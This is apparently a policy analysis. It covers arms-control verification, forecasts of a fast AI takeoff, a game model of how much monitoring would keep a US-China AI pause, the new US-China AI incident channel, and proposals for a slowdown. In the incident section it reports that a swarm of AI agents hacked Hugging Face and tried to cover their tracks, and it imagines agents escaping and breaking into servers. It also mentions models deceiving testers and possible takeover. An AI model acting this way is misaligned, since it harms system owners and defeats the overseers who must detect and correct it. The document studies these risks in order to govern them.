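Fear is a less reliable explanation. The test ban came nine months after the settlement over Cuba, and many accounts credit the crisis for it. But Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* finds it far from obvious that other Cold War near misses made governments much more open to arms control. One of these was a 1983 NATO exercise that some in Moscow may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. Good relations are not essential either. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* concludes from a wider set of cases that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

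### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals accept inspections far less often than one would expect, given that inspections expose cheating and arms races are expensive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the obstacle is the other information inspectors gather. A visit that shows a base contains no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to reassure the inspecting side, but not so much that this side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

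In their model, one state could arm secretly and the other watches. Each period, a secret effort succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state still detects it with probability *τ*. Leaving out the small discount for waiting one period, the first state will comply if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

*S* is the total the two sides save by having a deal, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward and take away after a violation. *G* is how much better off the cheater is if it arms successfully than if it is caught, and *k* is the cost of trying to arm. Successful arming becomes visible on its own, so *λ* also appears on the left.

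With invented values of 20 for *S*, 60 for *G* and 1 for *k*, if a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success each period, the watching state needs at least a 17 percent chance of detecting a failed one. If the chance of success is 30 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 79 percent, so weapons that a state can build quickly need much closer monitoring.

Suppose that any monitoring that detects more than 60 percent of failed efforts would reveal so much that the watching state would prefer to attack. With the slower weapon, any detection level from 17 to 60 percent would work. No level would work with the faster weapon, so the two states would arm or fight even though both would be better off with a deal.

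Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of failure. By 1996 it had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. American officials mostly took his refusals as proof that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

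States have most often agreed to limit weapons that they can watch from outside. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the naval powers agreed in 86 days to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They could not limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have exposed how few supplies it had. A nuclear freeze failed in 1964, but similar limits succeeded in 1972, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. The 1963 test ban likewise covered only the tests that each side could detect from home.

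A second solution is to design inspections that reveal less. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anytime and anywhere, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty instead placed inspectors outside one missile plant in each country. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without exposing the design of the permitted ones. Negotiators argued over inspections until the last stages of the talks, after they had settled the limits.

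Iran's interim deal was easier to monitor. Enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can learn a lot without entering military bases. Turning the uranium into a bomb is a smaller activity that a state could hide at many sites, and Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on it to be much harder to monitor safely. The 1991 withdrawals had no checks, which was possible because neither side saw much to gain by cheating.

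Syria avoided the trade-off partly by choosing which sites to declare. The inspectors went to the sites on its list, so Assad could admit them without exposing the rest of his program. They also worked for an international body. Coe and Vaynman suggest this as another way to avoid the trade-off, since such a body can report whether a state is complying and keep whatever else it learns secret. That works only if the inspected state trusts the body to keep its secrets, and Saddam had good reason not to trust it after the CIA used the UN teams.

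Coe and Vaynman's evidence is largely what officials said about the risks of inspection, and a government that plans to cheat will also complain about spies. It is most persuasive where officials raised the risk in private, as the British did between the wars and Saddam did on captured recordings. Outsiders rarely have such records during a negotiation, and a government's visible behavior can mislead them. Iraq blocked inspectors when it had no weapons left, and Syria helped inspectors destroy equipment while it was hiding bombs.

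## How much time a fast AI takeoff would leave

States settled the fastest arms agreements in one to six weeks, but usually took much longer to verify them. They would have to agree on an AI slowdown before the end of the takeoff window, the period between AI automating most AI research and AI far surpassing human experts. How long the agreement could last would depend on the response window, the time a country has to detect and respond to a rival's secret advance before the rival overtakes it.

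### Why progress may speed up

Staff at AI companies improve models by proposing changes, writing code, running experiments on large numbers of chips and training a new model with whatever worked. If AI can do this work, each better model speeds up work on the next one, a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe the classic scenario in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, where the loop comes from AI improving AI software. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that this loop could produce extremely fast progress even without additional chips.

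Progress in AI may not accelerate even when AI helps with the research, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose that, with this help, the first doubling of AI's capabilities takes six months. If each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, the first five doublings take about 20 months in total. If each takes 20 percent more, they take about 45 months.

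The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of this process by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding, which the group calls the automated coder milestone. In the second, AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill called research taste, until it can replace every human researcher. In the third, it improves itself with no human help. Experiments still need chips, so better coding helps less and less as the company runs short of computing power. In some simulations, AI goes from the end of the second stage to superintelligence in months, while in others progress stalls until more chips arrive.

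### Estimates of the takeoff window

Forecasts of takeoff length range from months to more than a decade, partly because they measure different things. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, gave a 30 percent chance that AI would go from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take under three years. By late October 2026 the group was also forecasting the time from automated coder to "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) puts the median forecasts for this step at 9 to 18 months. The 90th percentiles ran from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so every forecast gave at least a one-in-ten chance that the step would take 3.6 years or more.

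Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates a chance of about 60 percent that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and a chance of about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. Davidson and Houlden, who built the underlying model, call it extremely basic and "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

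People who expect a slower takeoff usually point to bottlenecks. Eth and Davidson examine two: training a model from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often uses a lot of computing power. If every generation needed a three-month training run, a nine-month takeoff would have room for only three generations. Eth and Davidson think companies could find ways around both problems, but when the AI Futures Project added training runs to its model in August 2026, the simulated takeoff became somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, also allows a 25 percent chance that unknown sequential steps would make takeoff last at least six months. But he and Lifland shorten the slowest forecasts because AI may also speed up chip design and production.

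In early 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a cautious forecast of when the window would start, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The note also criticized the AI Futures Model for depending too heavily on one uncertain input, how quickly AI learns to handle longer tasks. Changing that input could move the model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

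### How far AI has already sped up research

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, using internal data on released and unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

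The estimate is uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

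Faster coding is easier to observe than faster AI progress, but it is a poor measure of it because programmers still have to wait for experiments to finish. In surveys that the AI Futures Project cites, Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. An earlier METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because enthusiasts were less likely to take part.

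METR's report changed several forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of reaching that speedup by November. They now expect AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, governments will have less than twelve months between them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Opinions still differ widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to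 12 months, while the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which makes a short window more plausible than it was in the summer. But these forecasts extrapolate from only a few months of data from one company. A model that missed the acceleration by so much in three months could also be wrong about what comes next.

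### Why the date of the warning matters most

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes in his main scenario that AI takes 18 months to advance from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. He took the figure from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives it only "for the sake of example".

Progress in the model accelerates because Gan assumes that research with the same chips becomes ten times as productive over the takeoff, and that computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, so this growth doubles the pace once a year. Together, the two assumptions make progress about 28 times as fast in the last days of the takeoff as in the first.

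The table uses Gan's formula to show how much time remains when governments start to act at different points.

| Share of the capability index covered | Months left in an 18-month takeoff | Months left in a 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 18 | 36 |
| 25 percent | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| 50 percent | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 75 percent | 1.0 | 1.4 |

An 18-month takeoff reaches its halfway point at about month 15, leaving three months. That is slightly less than the 97 days between the first day of talks on Iran's interim nuclear deal and the day its measures took effect. Doubling the takeoff's length would give governments that start immediately another 18 months, but would give those that start at the halfway point only about five more weeks.

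This pattern depends heavily on the assumed tenfold rise in productivity. Without that rise, an 18-month takeoff would reach its halfway point in month 11, leaving almost seven months. Nobody can measure the index directly in a real model, so governments would have to estimate the halfway point from tests and company data.

Those signals can arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had as of July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that judgment 113 days after that date. In early November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" another threshold, which requires the pace of progress to double, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not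 work on its assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met that threshold. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree the automated coder has arrived, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones.

Faster research would not make cabinets deliberate faster. To illustrate the problem, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the last century's history at ten times its real speed, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. In the actual crisis, Kennedy's advisers needed about four days just to move from favoring an air strike to favoring a blockade.

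### How far ahead the United States is

The United States' lead is how many months its best AI is ahead of China's. The AI Futures Project put it at 4 to 8 months in early August 2026. Later that month, the project cited a gap of about seven months on an index that combines many benchmarks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also uses around seven months.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. This is longer than the American lead because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies use algorithms that Americans discovered and train their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. A halt in the United States would leave them with less and less to copy.

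Estimates of the lead also depend on which models analysts compare. A public index can cover only models that outsiders can test, so it misses the leading companies' unreleased ones. Security matters even more, because theft could erase most of a seven-month lead at once. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company soon trains an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself.

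The same lead in months can also correspond to very different gaps in capability. In Gan's scenario, a rival six months behind the leader starts with a gap of only 6 percent of the index. If it stayed exactly six months behind, it would have covered only 29 percent of the index when the leader completed it.

### The response window

Gan's model has a leader and a follower, which starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by borrowing from the leader. If its own research moves at a constant speed *a*, the capability gap is *G*, and borrowing closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month, the follower catches a leader that has stopped after

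ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

In the full model, the follower's own research also speeds up. At the start of a pause, borrowing closes the gap by 10.6 percent a month and the follower's own research by about 2.4 percent. When half the gap remains, borrowing contributes half as much. Gan chose the model's values so that catching up takes 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate. Those values imply that borrowing supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured directly.

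Now suppose both countries agree to pause, and the follower secretly resumes. The leader keeps its lead only if

detection delay + restart delay < catch-up time.

Catch-up time shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. In the model, they can keep installing chips, so computing power is 4 times as large after one year and 16 times as large after two. A secret program can therefore do research twice as fast if it starts after one year, and four times as fast if it starts after two. Borrowing does not speed up, so catch-up time falls more slowly than research speed rises, from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. A detection system that takes ten months would catch a program started on the first day of the pause in time, but it would catch one started a year later only after the follower had overtaken the leader.

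### How much monitoring would deter cheating

Gan then asks whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring. He gives each government 2.5 points if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond. If the other government detects this in time, it restarts its own program and both get 1.0.

Cheating does not pay if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month that it would expose a secret program. If those findings arrive at random, a 32 percent chance within a window of *w* months requires

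0.383 / *w* findings a month.

With a 12-month window, this is 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Pausing together is worth 1.5 points more to each government than racing, and a rate of one finding a month would reduce each one's payoff by 27 points. Neither will therefore agree to more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Within the 0.0556 ceiling? |
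|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The required monitoring reaches the ceiling when the window is 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556). Catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost more than either government gains from the pause.

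Deterrence is a weak standard here because a government that cheated anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would require a rate of about 0.19 findings a month on the first day, more than three times the ceiling.

### What the 18.9 months depend on

Month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last, because the point values and the cost of monitoring are invented. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. The main example also assumes a planned pause of 36 months, no delay in restarting, and a fixed 12 months for the follower to respond if the leader cheats.

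| Change to the main example | Last month in which both governments would keep to the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |
| Follower borrows nothing but matches the leader's computing power | Never |
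| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |

The length of the takeoff barely matters in this table because Gan kept the initial catch-up time at 12 months. A follower that matches the leader's computing power but borrows nothing catches up in 4.4 months, which is already below the critical 6.89 months at the start. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement with such a follower possible. Gan also finds that halving the rate of borrowing, for example through better security, lengthens the initial catch-up time to 14.9 months, and that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3 months.

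The model leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn military and technical secrets, a risk Coe and Vaynman consider central to arms control. Including it would probably make the date earlier. Better inspection technology or a limit on new chips would make the date later. The AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, includes a five-year pause, so it would need measures like these.

Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In his main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader. But even if the leader stays paused for the full 36 months, it reaches top-expert-dominating AI first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The response window is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the follower can exploit it before the leader recovers.

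## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, almost three years after they first decided to hold talks on AI. An early warning could be valuable because a fast AI takeoff could leave governments only a few months to act.

| Step | Date | Days since previous step | Days since the decision to talk |
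|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping decide to hold talks on AI | November 15, 2023 | | 0 |
| Officials meet in Geneva | May 14, 2024 | 181 | 181 |
| Biden and Xi issue a statement on nuclear weapons in Lima | November 16, 2024 | 186 | 367 |
| President Donald Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to a new dialogue | May 15, 2026 | 545 | 912 |
| Talks in New York; Washington proposes an alert system | September 20, 2026 | 128 | 1,040 |
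| The White House announces the channel | September 25, 2026 | 5 | 1,045 |
| Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | November 19, 2026 | 55 | 1,100 |

The Geneva meeting led to one concrete understanding, the Lima statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed, leaving the longest gap in the table, which spans the change of government in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames the lapse mainly on staffing. White House aides and diplomats had run the channel, and no institution with both technical knowledge of AI models and authority over them had a stake in it.

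After the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI talks could start within four to eight weeks (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China). They started after 18 weeks, as part of trade consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

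The two governments then took five days to agree on little more than that a channel should exist. The Washington–Moscow hotline agreement, which also settled the technical details, took 190 days from proposal to signature.

### Two versions of the agreement

Each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side.

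| | White House, September 25 | Chinese State Council, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| The dialogue | Already established | Agreed on |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who staffs the line | Not stated | Not stated |
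| How fast a reply is due | Not stated | Not stated |
| What follows an alert | Not stated | Not stated |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government continued to use "AI", as did the state news agency Xinhua in *Urgent* (2026). The difference is probably harmless, but researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, and an official who read "SI incidents" that way might decide that a fault in a current model did not qualify.

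The blanks in the lower half of the table are a bigger problem. Bessent has given runaway AI agents as an example of a major risk (Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制*, 2026). But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. On November 17, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement about staffing or the response to an alert.

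The 1963 hotline agreement was also vague about when to use the line, but it at least committed each government to delivering messages promptly to its leader.

### What each side wants

Bessent, who runs the trade talks that led to the AI dialogue, has described the most practical agenda. On November 10 he said he expected the two sides to set up the alert channel and exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

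In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi also urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Chinese experts who favor cooperation attach conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both countries to share incident reports and testing methods, and says China would not accept a framework defined by the United States alone. She would limit the talks to high-risk subjects, so that neither government could use safety to justify restricting civilian AI or the movement of scientists. She also wants developing countries to have a voice. An alert line could meet her first two conditions without conflicting with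 Kratsios's position. The third would be harder to meet because it points toward the kind of global governance he rejects.

### After Shenzhen

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump also told NBC that the two had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

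It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place as a separate meeting. On October 8 a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not give its date or say whether senior officials would attend, and referred the reporter to the "competent department" (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation there as the exchange. But five days after the summit, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as scheduled for November.

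It is also unclear whether the channel works. Washington and Moscow sent their first test messages 71 days after signing the hotline memorandum. For the United States–China channel, 71 days after the September announcement is December 5, 2026.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expects them to address tariff cuts and the trade truce. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so progress on the channel is more likely to come from the leaders' meeting than from the full summit.

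### How an alert would travel

In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Suppose that, in a similar incident, an American company discovers that AI agents it was testing have escaped and are breaking into servers, some of them in China. A warning would have to pass through seven steps.

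1. The company notices. Its staff have to find the agents, work out what they are doing and convince managers that the problem is serious. The OpenAI agents reportedly tried to cover their tracks, which would slow this down.
2. The company tells a government. Its lawyers may argue over whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident, and a state law may send the report to a state office, not to Washington.
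3. Washington assesses the report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience of testing advanced models, but it is not a regulator and relies on voluntary agreements with companies. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have more authority but narrower missions. The agencies could lose hours deciding who is in charge.
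4. Washington decides whether to warn Beijing. Intelligence officials may want to keep the details secret, and the company may fear for its reputation. Bessent leads the talks, but his staff is small and his department has little experience with AI.
5. The message crosses. American officials need to know whom to contact. The foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation in 2024, but He Lifeng's trade team handled the talks in September 2026. Timing matters too, since 5 p.m. on a winter Friday in Washington is 6 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing.
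6. Beijing assesses the warning. At least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies have some claim to the subject, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating dangerous models. Officials would also have to consider whether the Americans were telling the truth.
7. The leaders decide what to do. Chinese officials have left earlier American calls unanswered while they waited for the leadership's position, and a technical warning could wait in the same way.

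Asia Society describes the problem in steps 3 and 6 as a gap between expertise and authority, because the people who understand the models are not the ones who can commit the government. CAISI's recent history suggests that its position is weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

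The law sets deadlines only for the second step.

| Rule | Deadline for the company | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | New York State |
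| The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |
| China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other companies | Regulators and, for critical infrastructure, the police |

These deadlines are maximums, and a company could call the federal government within minutes. But a company that used all of California's 15 days would take longer to report an incident than Kennedy and Khrushchev took to agree on terms in 1962. California may then pass the report to the federal government, but does not have to.

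The Chinese deadlines are much shorter, so an alert about a Chinese company's agents might reach national officials the same day. But those deadlines apply to damage to networks and data, and may not cover a model that deceives its testers in a laboratory. None of the four rules requires a government to share information with a foreign rival.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Whether a government would send an alert depends on what has gone wrong. If its companies' AI agents are attacking servers in the other country, the victims will probably notice anyway and may mistake the accident for a deliberate attack, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned. The government then has a strong reason to explain quickly, as Lyndon Johnson did over the hotline in 1967 when American planes flew toward the *Liberty*.

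A stolen model is a harder case. Both governments want to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, which Bessent described in May as the purpose of the talks. But a warning would reveal that an American company had poor security, and Washington might suspect that the thief was working for China.

A government has the least incentive to warn its rival when a company finds something alarming inside its own laboratory, such as a model that has begun to improve itself without human help. No outsider has been hurt, and a warning would reveal how far ahead the company was and what was worth stealing. Yet these warnings would help governments most in a fast takeoff.

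Current tensions between the two countries make all three cases harder. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models' output in "malicious campaigns", and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

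George Chen of The Asia Group, a consulting firm, thinks the talks will become substantive only after the two sides trust each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University disagrees about the alert system, which he thinks requires only that both sides admit they share weaknesses. Sun is probably right about accidents that cross borders, where self-interest is enough without trust, but Chen's point is stronger for discoveries inside a laboratory.

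A government could also use the channel to deceive, by carrying out a cyberattack and then sending an alert that blames a runaway AI. The receiving side would need a way to check the claim, such as technical records from the company, but those records might expose how the agents broke in. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks the two governments could easily set up the alert system but questions whether they would use it effectively.

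### Making the channel usable

Sun proposes designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents and agreed emergency procedures. Naming the contacts looks easiest, since it requires no agreement about what is dangerous. Each government would do best to name two, a technical specialist who can judge a report and an official who can reach the leadership at night. CAISI is the obvious American choice for the first role, but it also assesses Chinese companies' models for the US government, which Asia Society thinks makes it an awkward diplomatic partner.

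Agreeing on definitions will take longer. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wants the two sides to settle what counts as a major risk, which events they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report (Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Washington would probably not accept penalties. Washington and Beijing could more easily agree on a short list of events, like the one Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1971, and add to it later.

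Xiao suggests joint or parallel exercises based on imagined incidents. In a parallel exercise, each government would work through the same scenario at home and compare only selected results, so neither would have to show the other how it responds to a cyberattack. Even a simple drill would show whether a message sent on a Friday evening reached anyone with authority by Saturday morning. Using the channel regularly would also help. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a "habit of talking" between the two capitals.

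As Harjani points out, the plan omits companies, although they would usually be the first to know about an incident. A federal rule requiring companies to telephone a named office within hours would shorten the second step by days. California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could start building trust with China before Washington did. California already collects incident reports, but it cannot represent the United States in a crisis.

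In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that an alert system helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a powerful model. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would be a modest start.

Asia Society expects that building a working set of channels and small confidence-building measures will take at least one to two years. It suggests starting with risks that both governments already recognize. It thinks nuclear, biological and chemical misuse may be the easiest subject, because neither government wants other countries or groups to acquire such weapons. Cyberattacks are more sensitive because each government accuses the other of them, but they are also the AI incidents most likely to cross the border without warning.

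## Whether rivals could agree an AI slowdown in time

Several groups have published plans for what the United States and China should do if both countries' leaders decide that frontier AI is moving too fast and want a slowdown. The plans differ mainly in how good the checks must be before the limits begin, which largely determines how soon each plan could start.

### Four plans

The fastest plan dates from September 2026 and is modeled on the Cuban missile crisis. It assumes that a president who suddenly becomes alarmed will work with a few advisers and whatever tools are ready. They would rush to reach an interim deal in two to four weeks, giving the American and Chinese governments about three months to develop better checks for a lasting agreement. American companies would sign a charter setting out what they would not train and how they would check each other, and a deal with China would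 require close monitoring of the few data centers large enough to train self-improving AI.

This plan would let AI development continue for now, but stop it before AI begins to improve itself without human help. Companies would find that easier to accept than an immediate stop, but somebody has to recognize the right moment. METR took 113 days to publish its judgment on Anthropic's early warning threshold, longer than the interim deal would last.

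Whole-lab inspection relies on people instead of devices. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read messages, code, work logs and records of computer use, but not change them. Much of this evidence already exists because most companies log their experiments. Inspectors could look at the jobs using the most computing power, cap how long AI agents work alone, and restrict post-training, the training that improves a model's skills after the first, largest round.

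The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has written a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year.

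In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario that recommends a course of action, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides can audit. Companies keep training models there, up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together.

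| Plan | Main limit | Who checks | Its own timetable | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim deal | Training that could lead to self-improving AI | Intelligence services and inspectors | 2–4 weeks to agree; buys about 3 months | A list of usable tools and prepared advice for the president |
| Whole-lab inspection | AI research without humans; post-training | Inspectors from both countries inside companies | None | Inspectors, but no new technology |
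| MIRI's draft treaty | Size of training runs; some research | A new technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | All but small groups of chips registered within 120 days of taking effect | Good information about where chips are |
| Plan A | A shared ceiling on capabilities | Auditors and monitoring devices | Superintelligence delayed by ten years | Devices that are 1–2 years away |

### What could be checked in the first weeks

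Governments could find the largest data centers almost immediately, because a site with 100,000 advanced chips uses as much electricity as a small city and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites a tenth that size. Sales records also help, since one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). But a sales record may show only the first buyer, and smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China.

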